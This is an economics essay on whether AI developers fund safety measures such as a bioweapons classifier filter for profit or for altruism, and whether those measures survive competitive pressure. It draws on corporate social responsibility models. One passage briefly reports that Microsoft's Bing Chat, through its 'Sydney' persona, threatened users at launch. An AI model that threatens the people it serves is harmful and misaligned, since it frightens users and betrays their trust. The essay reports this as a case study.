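# Strategic and altruistic motives for safety investment by AI developers

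## What counts as a strategic or an altruistic motive

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, spend money to keep their systems from causing harm. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, screen user requests, guard model files against theft and employ researchers to study how models fail. Some of this goes beyond what the law requires. The companies give both commercial and moral reasons for the spending. They say that safe products keep customers' trust and prevent lawsuits, and that it is right to protect people who could be hurt by a product they never bought.

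Economists and management scholars have argued about strategic and altruistic motives in other industries for more than fifty years, under the name corporate social responsibility (CSR), which means what a firm does for people or the environment beyond what the law requires. The distinction matters in practice because whether a company adopted a safety measure because it is profitable or because it is right may affect how long the company keeps it when rivals gain by skipping it.

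### One filter, two justifications

One example of a safety investment is a filter that blocks help with biological weapons. A chatbot trained on scientific text may be able to give useful advice on growing or modifying a dangerous pathogen. To block this, a developer can run a second, smaller model (a classifier) alongside the chatbot. The classifier scores each question and answer for signs of weapons work, and the system stops the exchange when the score passes a threshold. The developer pays for extra computing on every exchange and for staff who update the filter as users find ways around it. The filter also turns away some honest customers, such as vaccine researchers whose questions look like an attacker's, and they may switch to a rival with a looser filter.

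A finance director could defend spending on a filter that stops an AI product from helping users make a pathogen on purely strategic grounds, because an attack traced to the product would bring lawsuits, hostile regulation and the loss of large customers. A colleague could defend it on altruistic grounds, arguing that the company should protect the people a pathogen would kill, who are mostly strangers to it, even if it never recovers the cost. Economists call the risk to those strangers an externality, a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction that its price does not reflect. Both defences can be sincere, and the filter would be the same under either.

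A firm has a strategic motive for a practice when it adopts the practice because it expects its long-run profit to rise. It has an altruistic motive when it adopts the practice for the good of others, even if this reduces profit somewhat. Because the first definition refers to long-run profit, a safety filter that loses money for ten years is still strategic if managers see it as insurance against a ruinous loss later. Motives are mixed when both considerations influence the people who decide. A firm's stated reason is the justification it gives in public, which may differ from its motive.

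The test is whether a practice persists under competitive pressure. Competitive pressure is the profit, market share or lead that a firm expects to lose to rivals by keeping the practice. Persistence means that the practice keeps its content and its funding after it starts to put the firm at a disadvantage to its rivals. A practice can lose one and keep the other. A developer can keep its filter in name while raising the threshold until it blocks almost nothing, or keep the written policy and dismiss the team that carried it out.

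### Friedman on whose money it is

In *A Friedman doctrine*, an essay for the *New York Times*, the economist Milton Friedman (1970) argued that only people can have responsibilities. The same applies to motives, so "the firm's motive" is shorthand for the motives of whoever decides. For Friedman that was normally an executive, employed to run the business as its owners wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. An executive who cuts pollution further than the law requires or the company's interest warrants is therefore spending the shareholders' money if returns fall, the customers' if prices rise, and the employees' if wages drop. Friedman compared this to a tax that no voter had approved. By his standard, a chief executive may run the weapons filter if it is profitable or the law requires it, but not at the owners' expense out of concern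 for strangers.

Milton Friedman allowed two exceptions to his rule that managers should pursue profit. A sole proprietor may give up profit for a cause because he is spending his own money. Owners may also found a corporation for a charitable purpose, such as a hospital, whose manager's goal is that purpose rather than profit. The second exception is relevant to AI developers whose charters name a public mission, because altruism was part of the terms their investors accepted.

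Friedman also doubted that an executive could act altruistically for long. Shareholders may fire him, and customers and employees can leave for firms "less scrupulous in exercising their social responsibilities". This is an early version of the argument that competition makes altruism hard to sustain.

Friedman also thought that "social responsibility" was often a cloak for actions that self-interest already justified. A large employer in a small town may pay for local amenities because they attract good staff, hold down the wage bill or reduce pilferage, and then earn goodwill by describing the spending as a service to the community. Friedman would not call on executives to stop, because that would mean asking them to put a social aim above profit, but he admired owners who disdained such tactics as "approaching fraud". Similarly, an altruistic reason on an AI company's safety page is weak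 evidence of an altruistic motive if giving that reason is good for business.

### Sorting conduct by motive

In *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy*, the Stanford economist David Baron (2001) turned Friedman's suspicion into a classification of three motives for a firm to give something up for others: profit maximisation, altruism, and threats by an activist. "Private politics" is his name for campaigns that press a firm directly rather than through lawmakers or courts. A developer that installs the weapons filter to head off a boycott has a strategic motive under the definitions above, because it acts to avoid a loss. The threat still deserves its own label, because a practice adopted under threat is secure only while the activists keep watching.

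Baron later defined his terms more precisely. In a lecture reported in Bastianutti (2011), *Meeting with David Baron and introducing private politics*, he used "corporate social performance" for conduct regardless of motive and reserved "responsibility" for conduct motivated by moral duty. He believed that most social performance was strategic. The lecture's examples of moral conduct were refusals to pay bribes or accept censorship (Unilever leaving Bulgaria, Google in China), with the caveat that economic motives also played some part in these cases.

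McWilliams and Siegel (2011), in *Creating and Capturing Value*, define strategic CSR as any responsible activity that lets a firm achieve a sustainable competitive advantage, "regardless of motive". That definition may suit a study of business strategy, but it would make "strategic CSR persists" close to true by definition, since a practice that brings lasting advantage will usually last. Baron's division by motive leaves open whether strategic CSR persists, because managers who expect a practice to be profitable can be wrong.

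Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in *Individual and Corporate Social Responsibility* (2010), offered three accounts of why firms behave responsibly. In the first, managers tend to chase short-term results, and a firm that resists doing so makes more money over time. In the second, the firm does good on behalf of stakeholders who are willing to pay for it, whether customers through higher prices, employees through lower wages or investors through smaller returns. The third is philanthropy by insiders, in which managers or directors use the company's resources to follow their own charitable wishes.

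All three could explain the weapons filter. It may prevent a lawsuit some years off, talented researchers may accept less pay to work at a developer they consider careful, or a founder may simply insist on it. Giving on behalf of stakeholders is hard to classify as either strategic or altruistic. The altruism belongs to the researchers, and a firm that cares only about profit will act on it as long as they accept lower pay in return. Friedman's complaint applies to insider philanthropy and not to this kind of giving, since he objected only to executives who spend a firm's money differently from how its owners would have spent it.

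Motives can also differ between levels of a firm. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2017), in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility*, describe how the drug company GlaxoSmithKline set up a unit for the least developed countries in 2012 and rewarded it for sales volume rather than profit. Drugs there became much cheaper. The company hoped for a larger market share, and rivals followed. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm point out that owners who care only about profit may benefit from appointing a manager known to have a social concern, because the appointment commits the firm to a course that rivals must take into account. Albuquerque and Cabral (2022), in *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility*, similarly conclude that shareholders can gain by using a mission statement to bind the firm to a purpose beyond its own value. The manager in such a firm may be wholly sincere, but how long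 she keeps her post depends on owners with a different motive.

### Porter and Kramer on what lasts

*Strategy and Society* (Porter and Kramer, 2006) focuses less on why firms do good than on which good works achieve anything. It lists four arguments that advocates of CSR used: moral obligation, sustainability, the "license to operate" that a firm needs from governments and neighbours, and reputation. Porter and Kramer found all four too general to guide a company's decisions. For instance, moral principles do not determine how a drug company should divide its revenue between subsidised care for today's poor, research into future cures, and dividends.

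Porter and Kramer's criticism of the reputation argument is the one most relevant to persistence. Firms in unpopular industries such as chemicals and energy sometimes fund good works, hoping the public will judge them less harshly in a crisis. Porter and Kramer replied that the link between good works and consumer attitudes is too indirect to measure. A programme with no measurable benefit is on "shaky ground", and a change of management or a swing in the business cycle can end it.

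People who hold that altruistic safety is fragile can find support in that passage, but it is about a vague profit motive. On this argument, the programme is fragile because nobody can show what it earns. A strategic practice with an unmeasurable payoff is therefore vulnerable in much the same way as an altruistic one. "Reputation" and "trust", which are hard to measure, are among the commercial reasons an AI developer would most naturally give.

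Porter and Kramer recommended that firms concentrate on what they called strategic CSR, a small number of initiatives in which the benefit to society and the firm's competitive position reinforce each other. Volvo, for example, built its market position on safety, and Toyota's hybrid Prius gave it a lead so large that Ford and others licensed the technology. Porter and Kramer contrasted this with responsive CSR, which covers good citizenship and reducing harm from the firm's own operations. A firm that reduces its harms better than others also gains an advantage, but they expected that advantage to be temporary, as with any operational improvement.

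The weapons filter looks more responsive than strategic under this scheme. Volvo buyers benefit from the safety they pay for, whereas the filter mostly protects people who have no dealings with the developer. A company could still try to make safety its selling point, but Porter and Kramer's evidence that this works consists of successful examples they picked themselves, without a comparison group of safety-minded firms that failed.

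### The counterfactual test, and why outsiders can rarely run it

The natural test for motive is counterfactual: would the firm keep the practice if the profit reason vanished? A little notation shows what the answer would establish. Borsenberger, Cremer and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic vs. altruistic Corporate Social Responsibility*, define types of firm by what enters their objective. A basic strategic firm maximises profit and considers its emissions only so far as customers react to them. An environmentally committed one maximises profit minus a share $\delta$ of the cost that its emissions impose on society. (Their "fully committed" firm maximises the welfare of society as a whole.)

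The same idea carries over to a single safety practice. Let $c$ be its yearly cost, including business lost to rivals, and $b$ the profit that managers expect it to bring or save. Let $h$ be the harm to outsiders that it prevents, in money, and $\delta$ the weight that the decision-makers give to that harm. They keep the practice as long as

$$b + \delta h \ge c.$$

For a purely strategic firm, $\delta$ is zero and only $b$ counts. The test is whether $\delta h$ alone would cover the cost if $b$ were zero.

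Suppose the weapons filter costs 10 million dollars a year. If $b$ and $\delta h$ are each 12 million, either motive is enough on its own, and the developer would keep the filter if it lost one of them. If each is 6 million, the developer has the filter only because both motives are present. It would drop the filter without the profit reason, even though altruism had contributed to the original decision. Passing the test therefore shows that altruism is sufficient, but failing it shows only that altruism was not enough on its own.

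The inequality implies that, with $b$ and $c$ held fixed, a firm that gives some weight to outsiders keeps the practice in every case where a purely strategic firm would, and in some others. The claim that strategic safety lasts longer therefore needs a further assumption. One possibility is that practices adopted for profit tend to have larger returns or lower costs. Another is that $\delta$ itself shrinks under pressure, because investors replace the people who cared or because a firm that bears extra costs loses its place in the market, which formal models of competing firms explore. Friedman's warning about desertion and dismissal concerns this kind of pressure.

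Outsiders can seldom run the test because the profit reason seldom disappears completely. A law that exempted AI developers from lawsuits would remove one commercial reason for the filter, but pressure from customers, insurers and the press would remain. $b$ is what managers expect, and if Porter and Kramer are right about reputation, the managers may not have a figure for it themselves. Asking them does not help much either. In a lecture that Bastianutti reports on, Baron remarked that what people say on these subjects usually differs greatly from what they do.

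Researchers have tried to infer motive from patterns across many firms instead. In Bastianutti's account, Fernández-Kranz and Santaló reasoned in 2007 that morally motivated conduct should not depend on how competitive an industry is. They found more social performance in more competitive industries and took this as a sign that firms were using good works strategically, to stand out. In 2009, Baron and co-authors controlled for unrecorded differences between firms, and the effect of competition disappeared.

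Baron, Harjoto and Jo (2011), in *The Economics and Politics of Corporate Social Performance*, studied how firms' social performance varies with their financial performance. In consumer markets the two rose together, which fits managers who spend on good works when they can afford to. In industrial markets social performance fell as financial performance rose, which they read as consistent with moral management. Firms in both markets responded to social pressure. Such data can show little more than that firms' behavior is consistent with a motive. A manager who gives more in good years may be just as altruistic as one who gives steadily, but have more to give in those years. Averages over many firms also don't show why any one of them acted, and there are too few leading AI developers for this kind of statistical study.

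### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The claim examined here is that strategically motivated safety outlasts altruistic safety when competition makes safety costly. People who defend it often conflate two versions. In the first, which is about motives, a practice that a developer adopts because it expects to profit lasts longer than one it adopts for the sake of others. In the second, which is about stated reasons, a practice that a developer publicly justifies as good business lasts longer than one it justifies as a duty.

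A company's stated motive can differ from its actual one in either direction. A firm may act for profit and speak of duty, which is the case Friedman calls a cloak. Conversely, engineers who want to protect the public may persuade a sceptical board that a safety filter is good for the brand. The justifications companies favour also change over time. *The Business Case for Corporate Social Responsibility* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2011) links the growth of socially responsible investment funds to a shift in CSR theory, away from ethical or altruistic rationales and towards financial performance. A company whose reports follow this shift may only be addressing a different audience, with its motives unchanged.

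Public records contain stated reasons, so they are direct evidence on the version about stated reasons but only indirect evidence on the version about motives. The stated reason may also affect what a developer does later. A developer that sells the filter to hospitals as part of the service may have to write it into contracts, and one that presents it as a moral duty risks being accused of hypocrisy if it drops the filter. Either the contracts or the risk of that accusation could keep a practice in place, whatever the original motive was.

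### Confounders and five questions

Even if every safety practice with a moral justification lapsed within a few years and every practice with a commercial one survived, the justification, or the motive behind it, might not be the reason. For example, the weapons filter and a pause pledge (a promise to stop training or releasing a model if adequate safeguards are missing) differ in at least four respects besides the reason a developer might give for them.

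The most obvious difference between the filter and the pledge is how much the developer gives up. The filter uses some computing power and loses the developer some customers, while the pledge could lose it its whole lead over its rivals. The pledge is also less specific. A developer can state what share of test attacks its filter must stop, but "adequate" leaves room for argument exactly when the pledge would bind. Such vagueness is common outside AI too. Porter and Kramer noted that 64 percent of the 250 largest multinationals published CSR reports in 2005, but that companies rarely committed to explicit targets in them.

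The filter is easier to verify, since anyone with an account can send it test questions, whereas few outsiders can tell whether a training run went ahead on schedule. When something is hard to check, people measure what they can instead. Porter and Kramer found that one prominent sustainability index used board size to measure a company's community involvement, and that ratings often relied on unverified data from the companies themselves.

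The last difference is who can enforce the practice. A customer with a contract can sue, and a court can impose liability, a legal duty to pay for harm caused, but a promise to the public may give nobody legal standing to enforce it. Liability can also come late. Porter and Kramer write that evidence against asbestos mounted for more than fifty years before any company was liable, and that the claims then bankrupted many firms that had failed to anticipate them.

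These differences are unlikely to be random. Developers tend to use moral language for large, open-ended promises and commercial language for cheap, concrete features that customers can inspect. Simply counting which commitments survived would therefore attribute the effects of cost or enforcement to motive. Asking the same five questions about every AI case helps to separate motive from cost and enforcement.

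1. What reason did the developer state? The audience matters here, since a firm may tell investors one thing and the public another.
2. Who benefits? The answer may be customers, the firm itself, people outside the transaction, or some mixture. That a practice pays does not settle it: as *The Economic Case for CSR* points out, some CSR profits shareholders only at the cost of other stakeholders.
3. What does it cost, relative to rivals who do without it? The figure includes delay and lost customers, and it changes when rivals change their own practice.
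4. Who can enforce it? An enforcer needs terms specific enough for a breach to be clear, and enough access to notice one.
5. What happened under pressure? The practice may have kept its content and funding, shrunk behind an unchanged name, or gone. If it has never been costly relative to rivals, its survival so far is no evidence of persistence, however long it has been in place.

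## What happens when a strategic firm competes with an altruistic one

A rival that skips a safety practice can usually charge less, so a firm that keeps the practice expects to lose sales. How much it loses depends largely on whether customers pay for the practice through higher prices or owners pay through lower profit. Economists who have studied these two arrangements disagree about how competition affects good conduct.

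### When customers pay

*Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) models a market with as much competition as possible. Anyone may enter, every firm sells the same product and has the same costs, and firms care only about profit. Some customers value a public good, such as cleaner air or an end to child labour, and the rest are indifferent to it. Each firm announces a price and how much of the public good it will supply with each sale.

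Two kinds of firm survive because they serve different customers. One sells the bare product at cost to customers who are indifferent to the good work. The other does the good work and charges customers who care about it a premium that exactly covers its cost. The good work survives competition even though no firm in the market is altruistic, as long as altruistic customers keep paying for it.

They pay for too little of it, though. Let $G$ be the total amount of the public good, $f(G)$ the benefit that each caring customer gets from it, and $a$ the cost of one more unit. Each customer compares that cost with the benefit to herself alone, so the market stops at

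$$f'(G) = a.$$

The best level for all $n$ caring customers together satisfies $n f'(G) = a$, because each unit one of them buys also benefits the others. If the benefit grows with the logarithm of $G$, the ideal amount is $n$ times what the market supplies. Besley and Ghatak show that a somewhat higher standard would leave everyone better off, but firms cannot sustain it because any firm could attract the caring customers by offering a little less of the public good at a lower price.

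The result also requires customers to know what they are getting. When they cannot check, a firm can charge the premium and pocket it. Besley and Ghatak suppose that customers catch a cheating firm with probability $q$ in each period and never again pay it the premium, and that the firm values next period's profit at a fraction $\beta$ of this period's. Honesty then pays only if the premium is at least

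$$\frac{1-\beta+q\beta}{q\beta}$$

times the cost of the good work. With $\beta = 0.9$ and an even chance of detection, the premium has to be 1.22 times the cost. If the chance of detection is one in ten, it has to be 2.11 times the cost. Caring customers buy less at the higher price, and as $q$ approaches zero the practice disappears. A firm with something to protect, such as a brand or a patent, may therefore invite outside inspectors in, to raise $q$.

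People may also be willing to pay less than they claim. Besley and Ghatak cite British figures from 2005 showing that 83 percent of consumers intended to shop ethically regularly, but about 5 percent did so consistently.

### When owners pay

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer describes an owner who values ethical conduct and pays for it out of his own income. He spends more on it when he is rich and less when he is poor, as people do with most things they like. If a rival cuts its costs by hiring children, the market price falls, and an owner who refuses to hire them earns less and has less to spend on ethical conduct. In a market with no spare profit, he has to hire children too or close.

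Shleifer thus gives a reason why $\delta$, the weight that decision-makers give to harm to outsiders, could shrink under competitive pressure even if the owner and his moral views stay the same.

Shleifer's argument applies to conduct that cuts costs, which includes only some kinds of bribery. When a customs official takes a bribe to let an importer pay less duty than he owes, the importer can undercut honest competitors, who must then bribe as well or lose the business. Competition between firms does not spread bribes for permits that a firm is already entitled to, because these raise the firm's costs and give it a reason to complain to the police. Such bribes are still common, which Shleifer attributes to officials competing for lucrative posts and having to recover what they paid for them.

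Shleifer doubted that customers would punish bad conduct soon enough, since a subcontractor that refuses to employ children may go out of business before shoppers start to care. He thought moral persuasion was more likely to work on firms that earn profits above the competitive minimum, such as Nike with its brand or the richest universities with their endowments. He was optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and people with more money pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and as voters. He supported his argument with five cases (the others were executive pay, manipulated earnings and commercial ventures by universities) but did not measure how much of the conduct competition explains.

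The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Besley and Ghatak's customers cover the whole cost of the good work, so a firm that does it is at no disadvantage, whereas Shleifer's customers want cheap shoes. Both papers also imply that when customers cannot see good conduct or will not pay for it, firms need some spare profit to sustain it. However, Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, finds that markets with many small competitors are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by retreating into niches, or if the ethical dilemma provokes an emotional response.

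### Two firms and one pollutant

Neither paper puts a strategic firm and an altruistic one in the same market to see what each earns. Borsenberger and colleagues do. Their two firms sell similar services, such as parcel delivery, and each chooses how much to sell and how much carbon dioxide to emit per unit sold. (La Poste, the French postal group, helped to fund the research, and the paper names it as an example of a mission-driven firm.)

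Pollution saves money up to a point. Write $\gamma(e)$ for the saving on each unit sold when the firm emits $e$ per unit, so that $\gamma'(e)$ is the extra saving from polluting slightly more. Customers can see $e$ and dislike it. They value each unit of emissions at a cost of $\sigma$, and the price they will pay drops by that amount. A firm that cares only about profit therefore pollutes until the last bit of saving equals the last bit of lost price:

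$$\gamma'(e) = \sigma.$$

The strategic firm's emissions per unit stay the same whatever its rival does, because the rival's output and emissions do not appear in this equation. A rival that sells more pushes down the price of both services, but it does not change how much more customers will pay for a cleaner parcel than for a dirtier one.

The committed firm also counts its share $\delta$ of the social damage. If $\psi(E)$ is the damage from total emissions $E$, its rule is

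$$\gamma'(e) = \sigma + \delta\psi'(E).$$

The "fully committed" or welfare-maximising firm sets $\gamma'(e) = \psi'(E)$. It leaves out $\sigma$, which reflects customers' dislike of pollution, because including it would count the same damage twice.

Borsenberger and colleagues then give a numerical example. Producing a unit costs 1 plus $(e-5)^2$, where $e$ is emissions per unit, so the cheapest method emits 5 and the marginal saving from pollution is $\gamma'(e) = 2(5-e)$. Each unit of emissions does damage worth 1. Customers notice a fifth of this harm ($\sigma = 0.2$), and the committed firm counts three tenths of it ($\delta = 0.3$). The strategic firm solves $2(5-e) = 0.2$ and emits 4.9 per unit. The committed firm solves $2(5-e) = 0.2 + 0.3$ and emits 4.75. The welfare-maximising firm solves $2(5-e) = 1$ and emits 4.5, the socially ideal rate.

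From a starting point of 5, the strategic firm makes a fifth of the ideal cut and the committed firm makes half of it. If customers stopped noticing pollution, $\sigma$ would fall to zero and the strategic firm would return to 5, while the committed firm would emit 4.85. In this model, the rival cannot erode the strategic firm's cut, which depends entirely on customers' attention.

If damage rises linearly with emissions, $\psi'$ is constant, so the committed firm's emissions per unit do not depend on the rival either. If each extra tonne does more harm than the one before, a dirtier rival raises $\psi'$, and the committed firm responds by becoming cleaner, rather than lowering its standard towards the rival's.

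### What commitment costs

Commitment costs the firm money through its effect on sales. The table shows the outcomes when a strategic firm 1 competes with each of the three types of firm 2.

| Firm 2 | Output, firm 1 | Output, firm 2 | Profit, firm 1 | Profit, firm 2 | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 9.20 | 9.20 | 84.71 | 84.71 | 90.19 |
| Committed | 9.39 | 8.43 | 88.30 | 83.11 | 86.09 |
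| Welfare-maximising | 7.64 | 15.42 | 58.50 | about 55.5 | 106.89 |

Becoming committed costs firm 2 about 1.9 percent of its profit, while its rival's profit rises 4.2 percent. The cleaner technology accounts for very little of firm 2's loss. If firm 2 kept its emissions at 4.75 per unit but chose its output purely for profit, it would earn about 84.5, a quarter of one percent less than before it became committed. The rest of the loss arises because firm 2 counts the damage from every parcel and so delivers fewer. Its rival delivers more in response, which offsets nearly a fifth of the reduction in firm 2's emissions.

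AI developers face both kinds of cost. The weapons filter changes how a developer serves each request, much as cleaner technology changes how a firm delivers each parcel. A pause pledge commits the developer to selling less, at least for a while. In this model, selling less is several times as expensive as reducing the harm from each sale, even though the same concern for outsiders motivates both.

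Borsenberger and colleagues report a profit of 3.6 for the welfare-maximising firm and 58.50 for its rival, but the 3.6 is profit per unit. Under their pricing equation, this margin equals the damage that customers ignore, which is 0.8 per unit of emissions multiplied by 4.5 units of emissions per unit sold. On sales of 15.42 units, the firm's total profit is about 55.5. It earns roughly a third less than a strategic firm would, mainly because it sells far more at a much lower price, and it reduces its rival's profit by almost as much. Total emissions also rise, because the extra sales outweigh the cleaner method.

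The cost of commitment depends on how easily customers can switch. The parameter $\eta$ measures how far one firm's price falls when the other sells an extra unit. Borsenberger and colleagues describe $\eta = 0.2$ as greater substitution and $\eta = 0.7$ as greater complementarity. Their demand equations imply the opposite, because a higher $\eta$ means the rival's product takes more of a firm's sales. Under that interpretation, their results show that commitment costs more as the products become more alike.

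| $\eta$ | Profit if both are strategic | Profit of a committed firm | Loss | Gain to its strategic rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 109.39 | 108.49 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 84.71 | 83.11 | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| 0.7 | 72.62 | 70.21 | 3.3% | 6.9% |

These losses are modest, and a firm with patient owners could bear any of them. The exact percentages mean little because the researchers chose the parameters for illustration, but the pattern is more informative. A developer whose chatbot is hard to tell from its competitors' should expect to lose more by being altruistic than one with a distinctive product.

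### Leaving the market

The results change when Borsenberger and colleagues repeat the exercise with accelerating damage, $\psi(E) = (\theta/2)E^2$, where $\theta$ sets the scale of the harm. At $\theta = 0.01$ the outcome resembles the one above. At $\theta = 0.1$ they report that the welfare-maximising firm leaves the market and its rival becomes a monopolist with a profit of 132.36, whereas a committed firm stays and earns 54.58 against the rival's 108.15. At $\theta = 0.2$, they report, the committed firm leaves too. That last exit is doubtful, because the equations as printed leave the committed firm selling about 1.6 units, though this is only a sixth of what it would sell as a strategic firm.

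Borsenberger and colleagues conclude that strategic rivals can force responsible firms out, and they suggest production quotas for strategic firms as a remedy. "Force" is a strong word here, because no firm in the model runs out of money. At $\theta = 0.1$ the committed firm is still profitable, though it sells less than half as much as its rival. It shrinks because it judges that another parcel would do more harm than the sale is worth, and the welfare-maximising firm stops selling altogether for the same reason.

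A firm can therefore keep a safety practice while the practice becomes less common in the industry. At $\theta = 0.1$, the committed firm emits only 3.81 per unit, much less than in the earlier example, but most customers now buy from a firm that emits 4.9. Someone who looked only at the committed firm's policies would see that the practice had survived competition and become stricter.

### When thin margins help, and when they do not

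Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) show in *The Morality of Markets* that the independence from rivals holds beyond one example. The intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically each firm behaves, provided that prices can move freely, the firm weighs harm in proportion to its sales, and the cost of behaving better is also proportional to sales. Fiercer competition makes customers quicker to switch, so good conduct loses more of them. But it also cuts the profit on each sale, so each lost customer matters less. Under those conditions, the two effects cancel exactly.

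This result is hard to reconcile with Shleifer's account because the two differ on how an owner responds when his margins shrink. In Shleifer's account, the owner is poorer and so spends less on behaving ethically. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, he cares about harm as much as before but has less money at stake when he acts on that concern. Both responses seem possible in the same person, and we can't tell from theory alone which is stronger.

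The cancelling stops once the firm can no longer lower its price. A very ethical owner might want to sell at a loss to keep customers away from a worse rival, but most firms have to break even. The danger is greatest when customers prefer the less ethical product, as when patients choose the doctor who prescribes opioids most freely. A firm that has already cut its price to cost can then keep its customers only by relaxing its standards. Dewatripont and Tirole show that, as competition becomes extreme, every firm in such a market ends up behaving like the least ethical profit-making one, including non-profits, which also have to cover their costs. Their shared ethical standard need not fall to zero, because customers, staff or investors may still reward some good conduct.

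In the pollution example, a committed firm that sells at cost has an effective price of 2.0125, about one percent above the 1.99 of a strategic firm that does the same. The effective price is the firm's price plus the amount by which its customers mark the product down for pollution. Borsenberger and colleagues' firms compete by choosing quantities, which leaves both with comfortable profits, so this gap has little effect. If the products were identical and the firms competed on price, even this small gap would be enough for the committed firm to lose every customer.

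The weapons filter may have the same problem, because it turns away some legitimate users. A developer with no spare profit will come under pressure to loosen it, while one with large margins or tolerant investors can more easily keep it strict.

### When customers cannot see who is altruistic

Customers in the pollution model can see each firm's emissions as easily as its price. Few people can inspect an AI developer's safety work, so they may instead judge what kind of company it is. Candel-Sánchez and Perote-Peña (2024), in *How does corporate altruism affect oligopolistic competition?*, model customers who like to buy from altruistic firms but cannot observe altruism. They infer it only from whether each of two firms has done some visible good work, such as making a donation or obtaining an external certification.

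The signal is informative because Candel-Sánchez and Perote-Peña assume that good works cost an altruistic firm less. The most altruistic firms always do them, and the least altruistic never do. Firms in between do them only if the rival does not, because they gain more from the visible act when they alone perform it. So a firm's good conduct can depend on its rival after all when customers reward the reputation rather than the conduct itself.

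The effect of competition then depends on how much customers care. If they care little, few firms do good works, and stronger competition pushes more firms to stand out by doing them. If customers care a great deal, most firms already do good works, so doing them adds little to a firm's reputation, and a firm under pressure does better to cut its price. Suppose the maximum cost of a good work is 1. When customers put a weight of 1 on altruism, increasing competition by halving the difference between the two products (from 1 to 0.5) raises the expected number of firms doing good works from 0.34 to 0.35 out of two. With a weight of 2, the same change lowers the number from 0.64 to 0.63. In these examples, competition has much less effect than how much customers care.

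The assumption about cost is questionable. An altruistic manager may mind a donation less, but it costs the firm just as much. If the only advantage is in how the manager feels about the expense, the altruistic firm still reports lower profits to its investors.

### Where the models fit AI poorly

All of these models hold people's concern for others fixed, except Shleifer's, in which an owner's demand for ethics falls when his income falls. Borsenberger and colleagues treat $\sigma$ and $\delta$ as constants that competition does not affect. In practice, customers may stop worrying about a risk that has not materialised for some years, which would lower $\sigma$, and investors may dismiss an altruistic executive, as Friedman warned. The models therefore show what each motive does while it lasts, but not which lasts longer. How long $\delta$ lasts depends partly on whether a company's governance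 protects its mission from its investors.

A firm's choice may also change its rival's options. The pollution model rules this out by giving each firm its own fixed costs. Albuquerque and Cabral consider a clean technology that is expensive for one firm to adopt alone and cheaper when several adopt it, as with electric cars and charging stations. Two profit-maximising firms both stay with the old technology, although both would earn more if they switched together. If they first bind themselves to missions that value the clean technology, both switch and both profits rise. Neither wants to be the only firm with such a mission, but a firm that moves first may adopt one in the hope that its rival follows. The less selfish objective is then also the more profitable one, provided that rivals believe the firm is bound by it. Shared safety tests or common standards could work the same way for AI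 developers if they became cheaper as more companies used them.

These firms also are not racing to be first. A firm that charges slightly more loses slightly more business, which it can recover later by lowering its price. An AI developer that delays a model for safety testing may fear permanently losing its lead and the customers and investment that come with it. If being first is worth a great deal, a delay of a few months could cost much more than the 2 or 3 percent of profit in the pollution example. Models of AI races start with a large prize for being first.

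Pollution is also a poor model for accidents. Every sale produces a known amount of emissions, and the damage adds up. A catastrophic failure of an AI system is uncertain, and a careless developer may look exactly like a careful one for years. Customers then have little to notice, so $\sigma$ could stay close to zero until an accident happens. But an accident can destroy the firm that causes it, which gives even a purely strategic developer a reason to be careful that a polluter lacks.

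The way risks combine matters as well. With accelerating pollution damage, a dirtier rival gives the committed firm more reason to be clean. Suppose instead that two developers have independent chances $r_1$ and $r_2$ of causing a catastrophe that would do harm $H$ to everyone and could happen only once. The expected harm is

$$\left[1-(1-r_1)(1-r_2)\right]H,$$

and a small reduction in $r_1$ is worth $(1-r_2)H$ per unit of risk removed. The more reckless the rival, the less an altruistic developer achieves by being careful. If the rival's risk is one percent, the difference is negligible. If it is fifty percent, half the value of the developer's own caution has gone, and an altruist might reasonably decide to spend the money on making the rival safer.

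## When safety pays an AI developer, and when it does not

A developer that cares only about profit keeps a safety practice as long as $b$, the profit it expects from the practice, is at least the cost $c$. For most safeguards, $b$ consists mainly of avoided losses. The weapons filter makes a disaster less likely, but it saves the developer money only if the disaster would have cost the developer money. For that, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the developer and make the developer pay for it soon enough to matter to the managers who decide on the filter.

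Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a harm of size $H$ by $\Delta p$. It is worth $\Delta p\,H$ to society. To the developer it is worth

$$b = \Delta p\,H \times N \times T \times s \times d,$$

where $N$ is the chance that someone notices the harm, $T$ is the chance that they then trace it to the developer, $s$ is the developer's bill as a share of the harm, and $d$ is what a dollar paid on that future date is worth to managers today. Suppose $N$, $T$ and $s$ are each one half, and the bill arrives after two years, with managers valuing next year's dollar at 90 cents. The developer then saves about 10 cents for every dollar of harm it prevents. If any of the four factors is zero, it saves nothing. But $s$ can also be greater than one, because an offensive reply that does little damage may still lose the developer a large contract.

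A developer can hope to earn back the cost of safety by keeping customers' trust, attracting staff, avoiding lawsuits, paying less for insurance, meeting the requirements of business buyers and heading off regulation. The four factors vary widely between these channels.

### Customers and employees

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) starts from a standard argument in law and economics. If buyers know how safe each product is, they pay less for dangerous ones, and a careless company loses sales and reputation. The three researchers, all then at OpenAI, doubted that AI buyers would know enough for this to work. Consumers cannot judge the safety of aviation software themselves, and a complex neural network is no easier to judge, because its decisions are hard to explain.

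Customer trust gives developers the strongest incentive to prevent failures that customers see for themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users during its launch through an alter ego called Sydney. Users noticed at once and knew whose product it was, so Microsoft's reputation suffered immediately.

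The need for customers' trust does less to protect people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues describe a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. Car buyers want good brakes for their own safety, and the same brakes also protect pedestrians. The weapons filter offers the ordinary customer much less, because it mostly protects strangers.

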